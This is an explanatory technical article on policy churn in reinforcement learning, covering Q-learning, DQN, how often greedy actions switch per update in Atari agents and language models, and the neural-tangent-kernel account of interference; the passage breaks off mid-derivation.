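# Policy churn: how a learned policy's preferred actions keep changing during training

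## Value-based learning and the greedy policy

Policy churn is the rapid change in a reinforcement learning agent's preferred actions during training. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured it in agents learning to play Atari 2600 video games and found that a single training update typically changed the preferred action in about a tenth of all states. The changes continued after the agents' scores had levelled off.

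In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards rather than from correct answers. Schaul and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

### Q-values in a small game

CATCH, a toy game that Schaul and colleagues use as a test case, is simple enough to work through by hand. A ball drops down a small board one row at a time. The agent controls a paddle on the bottom row, and its three actions at each step are left, right, and stay. The state is the positions of the ball and the paddle. Suppose a catch earns a reward of +1, a miss −1, and every earlier step 0.

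A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise $R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$, where $R_1$ is the reward for the next move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a catch on the next move is worth 1, and a catch on the third move is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state or, more generally, its probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking each action $a$ in state $s$. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following some policy $\pi$ from then on:

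$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s, A_0 = a, \pi\right]$$

The Q-values in this example assume perfect play after the current move. In one CATCH position, the ball is three rows above the paddle and three columns to its right. Only three moves to the right in a row will catch it, so "right" has a Q-value of 0.81 while "stay" and "left" both have −0.81. In another position, the ball is six rows up and one column to the right. The paddle can take any of the three actions first and still get under the ball in time, so all three have the same Q-value, $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$.

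The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and the greedy policy always takes it: $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$, where the capital $Q$ stands for the agent's estimates. If the estimates equal the Q-values of perfect play, the greedy policy is optimal. In CATCH, when the ball is high up, the three actions tie, and a perfect player could choose any of them. Schaul and colleagues note that the optimal policy in CATCH has such ties in most states.

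### Learning the values in a table

When the states are few and the rules of the game are known, a program can store one Q-value per state and action in a table and calculate the right entries. Value iteration does this by sweeping through the table again and again, replacing each entry with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{b} Q_k(s',b)\right]$$

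In CATCH, the first sweep corrects the entries for a ball one row above the paddle, because the reward arrives immediately from there. The second sweep uses those values to correct the entries for a ball two rows up, and so on to the top of the board. Schaul and colleagues report that exact value iteration on CATCH finished in 10 steps. In general, every sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$, and a sweep leaves only the optimal table, $Q^*$, unchanged.

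Policy iteration also reaches an optimal policy. It computes the current policy's Q-values in full, switches to the greedy policy for those values, and repeats. Each round yields a strictly better policy unless the current one is already optimal, and a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvement must end. On a 16 × 16 grid divided into four rooms, Schaul and colleagues needed 37 sweeps of value iteration but only 3 rounds of policy iteration, though each round includes a full policy evaluation. If two actions tie and the program breaks ties inconsistently, policy iteration can switch between equally good policies forever and never meet a stopping rule that requires the policy to stay the same.

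Both methods need the rules of the game. Q-learning does without them and works from experience. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the agent moves one table entry part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves toward the target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The target is "bootstrapped" because it combines the reward with the agent's own current estimate for the next state. Suppose the entry is 0.50, the reward is 0, and the best entry in the next state is 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 0.63, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the entry rises to 0.513. No other entry in the table changes.

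An agent that took only the greedy action might never try a better one, so Q-learning usually uses ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. Tabular Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the agent keeps updating every state-action pair and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

### The deep Q-network

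No table can hold an entry for every possible Atari screen, and even if one could, the agent would learn nothing from one screen about a nearly identical one. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, which they named the deep Q-network (DQN). This is a case of function approximation, in which a single set of parameters $\theta$ (here, the network's weights) represents the values of all states. The network takes in the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each valid action. The games they tried had between 4 and 18 valid actions.

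Training alternates between playing and updating. The agent picks an ε-greedy action, observes the reward and the next screen, and stores the transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer. It then draws a mini-batch of $N$ stored transitions at random and takes one gradient step to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i - Q(s_i,a_i;\theta)\right)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s'_i,a';\theta^-)$$

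where $y_i$ is the bootstrapped target from Q-learning, or just $r_i$ if the game ended there. In the 2013 experiments the mini-batch held 32 transitions, the buffer covered the most recent million frames, and ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play.

The replay buffer is used partly because consecutive frames are so similar that training on them in order is inefficient. Mnih and colleagues give another reason. If the greedy action is to move left, the incoming data come mostly from the left side of the screen, and when the greedy action switches to moving right, the data shift to the right side too. The agent's preferences therefore affect its training data, which in turn affect its preferences. Sampling from a long stretch of past play weakens this feedback loop.

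The weights $\theta^-$ in the target belong to the target network, an older copy of the network being trained, which is called the online network. If the targets came from the online network, they would change as it trained, whereas the right answers in supervised learning stay fixed. The later, 2015 version of DQN, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) describe it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, therefore computes targets from the target network, which it refreshes at intervals and freezes in between. One of the two main agents that Schaul and colleagues measured makes 7,500 updates between refreshes.

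That agent uses double Q-learning, which chooses the best next action with one set of values and evaluates it with another. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. In van Hasselt and colleagues' version, Double DQN, the online network chooses the action and the target network evaluates it. Their values are still correlated because the target network is a delayed copy of the online network. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained both sets of values instead of copying one from the other, and their agent beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. An actor-critic agent instead keeps a separately parameterised policy (the actor) and adjusts its action probabilities directly, using learned values (the critic) to determine the direction of each adjustment.

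The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (November 2026) still presents value-based learning as a greedy policy derived from a Q-network, with ε-greedy exploration during training and a target network in the double Q-learning update.

The network uses the same weights for every state, so a gradient step on 32 transitions can also change the Q-values of screens that were not in the mini-batch. In a table, updating one entry leaves the others unchanged.

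### Why a small change in value can switch an action

The action gap in a state is the difference between its highest and second-highest Q-values. The advantage of an action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the state. Under the greedy policy, $V(s) = \max_b Q(s,b)$, so the greedy action has an advantage of 0 and the second-best action has an advantage of minus the action gap. In CATCH, with the ball three rows up and three columns across, the gap is $0.81 - (-0.81) = 1.62$. With the ball six rows up and one column across, the gap is zero.

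Let an update change the value of the greedy action $a$ by $\Delta_a$ and the value of some rival $b$ by $\Delta_b$. The rival overtakes when

$$\Delta_b - \Delta_a > Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$$

The greedy policy changes only when action values change relative to one another. Van Hasselt and colleagues make the same point about overestimation, noting that if all values were too high by the same amount, the preferences among actions would stay the same and the policy should be no worse.

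Suppose a partly trained agent estimates 0.592 for left, 0.590 for stay and 0.589 for right in the position where the ball is high and all three actions have the same true value. An update that adds 0.003 to the estimate for stay changes it by only about half a percent, but the agent's probability of moving left drops from 1 to 0 because the arg max selects only the highest estimate. In the position where the paddle must go right, the same update would not change the preferred action; the relative movement between the estimates would have to be more than 500 times larger.

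Switching between actions with equal true values does not reduce the expected return. If the values differ slightly, switching to the worse action does reduce it, and the loss can exceed the gap between them. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a two-state example. An agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, at a 50% risk of landing in a permanently bad state, or abstain and get nothing. The penalty in the bad state makes abstaining better by a small margin $\delta$. An estimation error just over $\delta$ then makes cake the greedy action, and the agent eats it at every opportunity, which lowers its expected return by $\delta/(1-\gamma/2)$, or about $1.8\,\delta$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The loss exceeds $\delta$ because $\delta$ measures the effect of eating cake once and acting optimally afterwards, whereas a greedy policy with a wrong estimate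 repeats the mistake each time the agent returns to the state.

Atari games tend to produce small gaps between action values. The games run at sixty frames a second and the agent usually chooses an action every four frames, so it makes about fifteen decisions a second. Bellemare and colleagues point out that each decision has little effect on the game. They plotted the gaps over an episode of Space Invaders and found that DQN's were much smaller than those from update rules they had designed to widen them. The plot covers only one episode of one game, but the argument about decision speed applies to any task divided into such short steps.

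### Three things "converged" can mean

People say that a training run has converged when the score has levelled off, or when the values or the policy have stopped changing. All three can happen together in a small tabular problem with a clear best action in every state, which may be why people rarely define the word precisely.

If the values stop changing completely, so does the greedy policy, provided the agent always breaks ties the same way. If the policy stops changing and the game stays the same, the expected score is also constant, and any remaining variation in the measured score is due to chance. The values may still be changing at that point. For example, in the CATCH position where the paddle must go right, an agent's estimate for "right" may climb from 0.3 towards 0.81 while its estimates for the other two actions fall towards −0.81. The agent chooses "right" throughout, even though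 its values change on every update.

A steady score doesn't imply that the greedy policy or the Q-values have stopped changing. When the ball is still high, a CATCH agent can go left after one update and right after the next without missing a ball, and its Q-values can keep changing too. Schaul and colleagues found that the greedy policy in the Atari game Pong kept changing even when play was arguably optimal.

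The greedy action can keep changing even when the value estimates have nearly stopped moving. If every estimate is within 0.001 of its true value, the greedy action is guaranteed to be correct only in states where the true values of the best two actions differ by more than 0.002. Where those values are equal, an error of any size can change the greedy action. DQN-style agents usually train with a fixed step size on random mini-batches, so their estimates never settle completely, and the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning does not cover them. Mnih and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learning with a non-linear approximator diverged, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists assuming that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

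In their CATCH experiments, Schaul and colleagues defined convergence by score. They tested the greedy policy every 100 training episodes and counted a run as converged once it achieved the maximum score for 100 evaluation episodes. An agent can meet this criterion at two points in training even if its greedy policies at those points choose different actions in most positions where the ball is still high.

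## Measuring policy change and how large it is

Policies with identical scores can still choose different actions, so a measure of the difference has to come from the action probabilities. Schaul and colleagues define the policy change between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in a single state $s$ as half the summed absolute differences in those probabilities:

$$W(\pi,\pi'|s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\right|$$

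Suppose the old policy moves left with probability 0.7, stays with 0.2 and moves right with 0.1, and the new policy has probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A probability of 0.2 has shifted from left to right. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to 0.4 because the shifted probability is counted twice, as a loss for left and a gain for right. Halving the sum gives $W = 0.2$. $W$ is 0 when the two policies have the same probabilities and 1 when no action has nonzero probability under both.

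Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training language models, also defines it equivalently as the smallest achievable probability that a draw from one distribution differs from a draw from the other. In the example, two actions drawn jointly can agree at most 80% of the time.

### Greedy policies and softmax policies

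A greedy policy puts all its probability on one action. If an update doesn't change the greedy action, every difference in the sum is 0, so $W = 0$. If the greedy action changes, the old action's probability falls from 1 to 0 and the new action's rises from 0 to 1. The differences add up to 2, and $W = 1$. $W$ is therefore always 0 or 1, unless the policy splits its probability among tied actions.

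If a state has two actions with Q-values 1.00 and 0.98, and an update swaps the two values, the greedy action switches, so $W = 1$.

A softmax policy changes more gradually. It gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy favours actions with higher values. At $\tau = 0.1$, the same update changes the probabilities from about (0.55, 0.45) to about (0.45, 0.55), and $W$ is about 0.10. At $\tau = 0.01$, the probabilities go from about (0.88, 0.12) to about (0.12, 0.88), and $W$ is about 0.76. So figures for greedy and stochastic policies are hard to compare, even when the action values have changed by the same amount.

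Random exploration makes little difference here. An ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.01 moves 0.99 of its probability when the greedy action switches.

### From one state to a whole training run

To get one number for a pair of policies, Schaul and colleagues average $W$ over states drawn from some distribution $d$:

$$\overline{W}(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\left[W(\pi,\pi'|s)\right]$$

Suppose an agent visits four states with frequencies 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and an update switches the greedy action in the third state only. The average weighted by visits is $0.4\times 0 + 0.3\times 0 + 0.2\times 1 + 0.1\times 0 = 0.2$. If all four states count equally, it is 0.25. For greedy policies, $\overline{W}$ is the share of states in which the preferred action switched, with each state weighted by $d$.

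Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, one per update. If performance levels off at update $P$, the cumulative policy change up to that plateau is

$$\overline{W}_{0:P} = \overline{W}(\pi_0,\pi_1) + \overline{W}(\pi_1,\pi_2) + \dots + \overline{W}(\pi_{P-1},\pi_P)$$

and the average change per update after it is

$$\overline{W}^{+} = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T-P}\,\overline{W}_{P:T}$$

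The limit is defined for training that goes on forever, so for a real run one averages over the updates between the plateau and the end.

The cumulative change can be larger than the distance between the first policy and the last because it counts every change along the way. If the greedy action in a state goes from left to right and back to left, the cumulative change for that state is 2, though its first and last actions are the same. The distance between the first and last policies can't exceed 1, but the cumulative change has no upper limit. In a greedy agent, a cumulative change of 10 means that states have switched their preferred action ten times on average.

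None of these quantities depends on reward, so a switch that corrects a fatal mistake counts as much as a switch between two equally good moves. $\overline{W}$ therefore measures policy change in general. Arguing that much of the change is churn requires other evidence, such as a flat score.

### Comparing a network with its own recent copy

Schaul and colleagues measured policy change using the target network, an older copy of the network that a DQN-style agent already keeps. The online and target networks are identical right after a refresh, and one gradient step later the online network is exactly one update ahead. They then ran a batch of states from the replay buffer through both networks. The fraction of states where the two networks give the highest output to different actions is an estimate of $\overline{W}$ for that single update. The same comparison made when the online network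 is $k$ updates ahead gives the change over $k$ updates.

The method takes little extra compute, but it samples the run sparsely. The DoubleDQN agent refreshes its target network every 7,500 updates, so the online and target networks are exactly one update apart only about 1,700 times in a run of 200 million frames. These measurements also always come just after the training targets have shifted, when updates may not be typical. This is probably a small problem, because Schaul and colleagues found similar levels of change in an experiment where the targets did not depend on a target network.

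Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, used a more general procedure. Once every thousand updates, they compared the current network with saved copies from each of the last several updates. Their definition of churn also requires that the states used for the comparison not be in the batch the network has just trained on, which separates side effects from changes that the update was supposed to make. In practice, they drew both batches at random from the replay buffer and accepted some overlap. Overlap was rare because a training batch had 32 transitions and the buffer held half a million, so the extra condition hardly affects the result.

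### The 2022 measurements

Schaul and colleagues measured policy change in two agents on 15 Atari games, with three random seeds per game and about 200 million frames of play per run. One was DoubleDQN with its original settings. The other was a variant of R2D2, a distributed agent with a recurrent network that carries memory from one frame to the next. It gathered experience from 192 copies of the game in parallel.

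On average, one update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states in DoubleDQN and about 6% in R2D2. The two agents have different networks, optimisers, learning targets and ways of sampling the replay buffer, so the effect can't be specific to one implementation. Three seeds per game is a small sample, but the finding doesn't depend on detecting small differences. The original DQN gave slightly higher figures than DoubleDQN, but this difference was smaller than the differences between games or between stages of training.

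The rate was usually highest early in training. Schaul and colleagues compared the first quarter of training with the last and found a clear drop only in R2D2. In DoubleDQN the rate stayed high, and in Pong it was still around 5% after the score had stopped improving.

They also found no feature of the games that clearly predicted the rate. The features they considered included the number of useful actions, how often rewards arrive, how large the rewards are, and how closely the score depends on staying alive.

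R2D2's policy changed more on DM-Lab, a set of 3D environments that the agent navigates from a first-person view, than on Atari. The average change across six DM-Lab levels was about 20% per update, over three seeds of 10 billion frames each. Schaul and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and suggest that the higher figure may come from the action set, because the agent can easily undo most DM-Lab actions on the next step. If the agent loses almost no reward by turning left now and turning back later, the Q-values of turning left and turning right should be close.

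A last preliminary experiment tested IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, on a subset of the Atari games with five seeds each. IMPALA learns action probabilities directly, so Schaul and colleagues could report both how much probability moved and the share of states in which the most likely action switched. They expected the first number to be smaller, for the reason shown in the softmax example. They describe the overall level of policy change as comparable to that of the value-based agents. It fell to zero by the end of training, but this is weak evidence about actor-critic learning because they had reduced the learning rate to zero on a fixed schedule, which stops the policy from changing.

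### What the number depends on

A figure such as 9% measures the change from one update, and updates vary widely in size. DoubleDQN trains on 32 transitions at a time and R2D2 on 2,560 (32 sequences of 80). The similarity between 9% and 6% is a little misleading, since R2D2 processes 80 times as much data per update. As Schaul and colleagues point out, splitting a large batch into many small ones creates more intermediate policies, and any back-and-forth between them adds to the cumulative total.

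Measured policy change also depends on which states are included. Every CATCH episode starts with the paddle in the centre, and Schaul and colleagues found disproportionately high policy change in the starting positions. This large difference went away when they started the paddle in random places. Other things being equal, the greedy action switches more in states that the agent trains on more often. A replay buffer contains many copies of those states, so an average over replayed states may well be higher than an average that counts every possible state once.

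Language models provide a more extreme case. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematical text, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The 5% of positions where the original model was least certain accounted for half the total change in log-probability, so the average change there was about ten times the average over the whole text.

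The amount of policy change expected from random choice depends on the number of actions. If an agent picked its preferred action at random before and after an update, the two picks would differ with probability $1 - 1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. This probability is 67% with three actions and 94% with eighteen. DoubleDQN had only the actions that each game uses, between 3 and 18, while R2D2 had all 18 in every game. A change of 30% would be almost half of the random level with three actions and less than a third of it with eighteen.

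Changes over many updates don't simply add up, so the measured difference isn't proportional to the interval between the two policies. In R2D2, Schaul and colleagues found that the difference between $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+k}$ rose quickly with $k$ and then levelled off, usually between 20% and 60%. After 100 updates, the policy didn't differ much more from the starting policy than it had after 20.

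If every state had a 6% chance of switching at each update, always to one of the other 17 actions at random, about 69% of states would have a different greedy action from their original one after 20 updates, and about 94% after 100. The measured curves level off well below these figures. Schaul and colleagues read this as consistent with churn in only a subset of states. It would also fit many states flipping between two actions, since such a state would be back on its original action about half the time. We can't tell these patterns apart from the average, and both probably occur.

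DoubleDQN's results varied more between games. In Gravitar, the policy change kept accumulating over more updates, whereas in Skiing it was almost as large after one update as after 100.

An average can hide how switches are spread across states and updates. An average of 10% could come from a different tenth of the states switching at every update, or from all of them switching at one update in ten. In R2D2's Skiing runs, the share of states that switched was always either 0 or 1, because the agent preferred the same action in every state and switched in all of them at once. The agent never learned to play the game well, and Schaul and colleagues infer that its Q-values barely depended on the state.

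### A million switches per state

DoubleDQN makes one update for every 16 frames of play. Over 200 million frames that comes to 12.5 million updates. At about 9% per update, the cumulative policy change is

$$12{,}500{,}000 \times 0.09 \approx 1{,}100{,}000$$

Schaul and colleagues use the rounder figures of $10^7$ updates and 10%, and also conclude that the agent changes its greedy action an average of about a million times in each state.

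Changes measured over long intervals level off, but the multiplication is still valid because the cumulative figure counts every switch, including switches back. It assumes that the sampled updates are representative of the rest. The calculation also doesn't follow a fixed set of screens throughout training, because the contents of the replay buffer change. The million switches "in each state" are an average, so the preferred action may switch far more often in some states and hardly at all in others.

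That total is specific to DoubleDQN, which makes small, frequent updates. R2D2 made only 40,000 updates in the same amount of play. At 6% per update, that is about 2,400 switches per state, less than 1/400 of DoubleDQN's total, even though the two have similar rates per update. Even 2,400 switches are hard to explain as steady progress towards better actions, because a state has at most 18 actions to choose from.

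### What tabular methods do

An oracle that jumps straight from the initial policy to the final one has a cumulative change of at most 1. To see how much switching learning needs, Schaul and colleagues compared this with exact value iteration and policy iteration on the 16 × 16 grid of four rooms. The agent starts in one corner and the goal is in the opposite one. They set all Q-values to zero at the start and divided the probability equally among tied actions.

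Value iteration accumulated a policy change of 0.57 over its 37 sweeps, no more than the oracle. It never moved probability to an action and later took it away. The total is below 1 because the initial policy already gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25. A state with a single best move therefore needs a change of 0.75, and a state where two moves tie for best needs only 0.5. The total for CATCH is even lower, 0.09, because the optimal policy also has ties in most of its states.

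Policy iteration accumulated a policy change of 1.82 in three rounds, or about 0.6 per round, which is several times DoubleDQN's change per step. So the deep agents are unusual because they keep changing at a high rate for thousands or millions of steps, not because they change a lot in any one step.

Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. The tabular methods do not learn from samples, and using a table does not guarantee a small total. The paper describes a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, in which the greedy action switches at every update. Suppose both actions are worth 1, the estimates start at 0 and 0.01, and the agent updates them in turn, moving each a tenth of the way to 1. The first estimate rises to 0.1 and becomes the higher of the two. The second then rises to 0.109 and passes it, the first rises to 0.19, and so on. Every update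 has $W = 1$, even without a neural network or noise. Because the two actions are equally good, the switching does not reduce the expected reward, but the cumulative change grows for as long as the updates continue.

### What practitioners expected

Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 deep reinforcement learning practitioners, including three of the inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of all states. The median answer was 1,000, and individual answers ranged from 1 to 1,000,000. The measured value in DoubleDQN is about one update.

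This was an informal survey, partly of conference attendees, so the exact median doesn't mean much. Its wording was also a little ambiguous, and some respondents may have left out switches that soon reverse. But the median was wrong by a factor of a thousand, and the range of answers suggests that most people in the field had never measured how often the greedy action switches. This is understandable, because the scores and losses that training software routinely reports don't show it.

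### Measurements in later agents

Tang and Berseth measured churn in DoubleDQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The share of states where two versions of the network had different greedy actions grew with the number of updates between them and reached more than 20% within 20 updates, averaged over training and six seeds. This supports the 2022 finding with separate code, smaller games and a reference batch chosen to measure churn.

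They also studied agents for continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers such as the forces on a robot's joints. The share of switched actions is useless there, because a deterministic controller that changes a force by a millionth has chosen a different action. They instead measured the distance between the old and new actions for TD3, an actor-critic agent with deterministic actions. They judged that TD3 and another actor-critic agent, SAC, churned less than DoubleDQN relative to the scale of their outputs. This comparison is rough because the units and tasks differ.

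*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) follows up the Atari measurements more directly. Its agent, BTR, combines DQN with a dozen or so later improvements and scores far higher than DoubleDQN on Atari. After BTR had trained for 200 million frames on the shooting game Phoenix, one gradient step changed its greedy action in 3.8% of states (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 4.2%).

Training the agent without Munchausen learning, which adds a bonus to the training target for actions that the current policy already favours, raised the figure to 11.0%. Training it without implicit quantile networks, which learn the whole distribution of future reward instead of only its average, lowered it to 0.5%. These two variants differ by a factor of about 20 on the same game and with the same batch size of 256, so the 10% figure does not hold for deep value-based learning in general. BTR's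 3.8% is not good evidence that policy churn is fading, because it describes only one game at the end of training. BTR makes about 781,000 updates in a run, and if the final rate held throughout, each state's preferred action would still change about 30,000 times.

Clark and colleagues also report a different quantity, "action swaps", at 36.6%. This is the share of time steps at which the greedy action differs from the one at the previous step in the same game. Even a fixed policy can have a high rate of swaps, because good play in Phoenix requires frequent changes of direction.

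### Language models

The definitions also apply to reinforcement learning of language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same half-sum formula at each token to compare the model in training with the version that generated the training text.

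In *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how single updates change a policy. They trained three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and rewards or penalises every token in an answer according to how that answer compares with the others. They recorded the log-probability of each token in a fixed batch of answers before and after a training step. They used the same training code for both measurements because the faster software that generates the answers can return slightly different probabilities for identical weights, which would have looked like a policy change.

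For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved in the opposite direction from what the reward was meant to produce. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, among rewarded tokens that already had a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after a single step.

Both results concern the direction of change, and neither counts how often the model's top choice switched. Cheng and colleagues count a token as boosted or suppressed if its log-probability changes by more than one millionth, so a token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.89999 is "suppressed" even though it is still by far the most likely token. The findings show that one update has widespread side effects in language models too, but they include no figure comparable to DoubleDQN's 9%.

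*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compares models' top choices before and after training. It uses four pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning, and compares their preferred next tokens on answers that the base model wrote to 500 mathematics problems. The preferred tokens differed at only about 1% to 4% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice was typically the base model's second choice.

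A full run of reinforcement learning changed these models' preferred token at a smaller share of positions than the share of states in which a single DoubleDQN update changes the preferred action. This is surely partly because DoubleDQN starts from random weights, while a pretrained language model already gives one token nearly all the probability at most positions in a sentence. Comparing the models only before and after training also gives just a lower bound on the cumulative change, because it misses preferences that switched and later switched back.

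## How one update changes actions in other states

The DoubleDQN agent draws 32 transitions for each update from a replay buffer of a million. If a typical update switches the greedy action in 9% of the stored states, about 90,000 states switch. At most 32 of those were in the batch, so nearly all policy churn happens in states that the agent wasn't training on in that update.

### From the weights to other values

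Take a batch with a single transition, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the training target and the current estimate:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)$$

A gradient step on the squared error changes the weights by

$$\theta' - \theta = \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

where the step size $\alpha$ absorbs the factor of 2 from the square. The gradient $\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$ has one entry per weight, which gives the sensitivity of $Q(s,a)$ to that weight.

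Now take a state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$ from outside the batch. Their Q-value depends on the same weights. If the step is small, the change in this value is roughly the change in each weight times the value's sensitivity to that weight, summed over all the weights:

$$Q(\bar s,\bar a;\theta') - Q(\bar s,\bar a;\theta) \approx \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top(\theta'-\theta) = \alpha\; k(\bar s,\bar a;\,s,a)\;\delta$$

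Here $k(\bar s,\bar a;\,s,a) = \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$ is the neural tangent kernel, which *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced for studying how networks train. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) derived this result for deep Q-learning. The kernel is positive if weight changes that raise one value also tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. For a batch of $N$ transitions, the change is $\alpha$ times the average of $k\,\delta$ over the batch.

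Tang and Berseth use the same expression for value churn, the change in Q-values for states and actions outside the batch. Value churn depends on the kernel, which is a property of the network, and on the errors, which estimate how wrong the network's current Q-values are.

The formula is exact for a table. Each weight is one table entry, so the kernel is 1 between an entry and itself and 0 between different entries. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) points out that a network with such a kernel would behave like tabular Q-learning. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect of an update on predictions in other states "interference", and note that an agent cannot generalise to new states without it. So learning about one screen from another always involves some value churn.

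Achiam and colleagues also derived a limit on interference that guarantees the values converge. For each state-action pair, it limits the sum of the absolute values of the pair's kernels with all other pairs. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal amounts of data on every pair, this sum must be no more than about 0.5% of the pair's kernel with itself. They call this condition extremely restrictive, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so an agent that violates it may still learn well.

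### When the greedy action switches

The greedy action switches when a rival's gain on it exceeds the difference between their values. Let $g$ be the greedy action in $\bar s$ and $b$ the rival. With the kernel formula for both changes, the condition after a step on $(s,a)$ becomes

$$\alpha\,\delta\,\big[k(\bar s,b;\,s,a) - k(\bar s,g;\,s,a)\big] > Q(\bar s,g) - Q(\bar s,b)$$

This is easy to check by hand for a linear agent. Suppose the agent describes each state with two features and has two weights for each of its two actions, left and right. An action's Q-value is the dot product of the state's features and that action's weights. The kernel between two state-action pairs is then the dot product of the two states' features if the actions are the same, and 0 if they differ.

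State A has features (1, 0.5) and state B has features (0.5, 1). The agent trains on (A, left) with an error of 1 and a step size of 0.1, so the two weights for left rise by 0.1 and 0.05. This raises the value of left in A by $0.1 + 0.5\times 0.05 = 0.125$. It also raises the value of left in B, which was not in the batch, by $0.5\times 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1$. The formula gives the same answer for B, since the dot product of the two states' features is 1 and $0.1\times 1\times 1 = 0.1$.

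If the values in B were 0.50 for left and 0.55 for right before the update, left rises to 0.60 and becomes the greedy action. An error of 0.4 would have raised left by only 0.04, to 0.54, and right would have stayed ahead. Closing the gap of 0.05 requires an error of at least 0.5.

The same step on (A, left) doesn't change the value of left in a state with features (−0.5, 1), because the dot product is 0. In a state with features (0.5, −2), the dot product is −0.5 and the value of left falls by 0.05. If left was ahead of right by less than 0.05 there, the agent now goes right, even though the only new information was that going left in A is better than estimated.

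Lyle and colleagues stress that the kernel measures how much an update in state A affects state B, which is separate from how similar the two states' values are.

In deep agents, the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, is often small compared with the values themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, after DoubleDQN had trained on the game Seaquest, the average action gap was about 0.04 while the average state value was about 15. In such a state, the top two actions can swap order if their values shift relative to each other by less than 0.3% of the state value. The paper warns that a little noise in the updates can make the policy switch abruptly.

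Lyle and colleagues found that, on tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained with temporal-difference methods had weaker interference than freshly initialised ones, and that their updates resembled those of a lookup table. A 9% switch rate is still possible because even weak interference can change the preferred action in a state with a gap of 0.04.

### Shared layers and moving features

A Q-network's last layer works much like the linear agent. The hidden layers turn the screen into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and each action has its own output weights $w_a$, so that $Q(s,a) = w_a^\top \phi(s)$. The difference is that the features now depend on trainable weights too. Let $J(s)$ be the matrix of sensitivities of the features to the hidden layers' weights. The kernel is then a sum of two parts:

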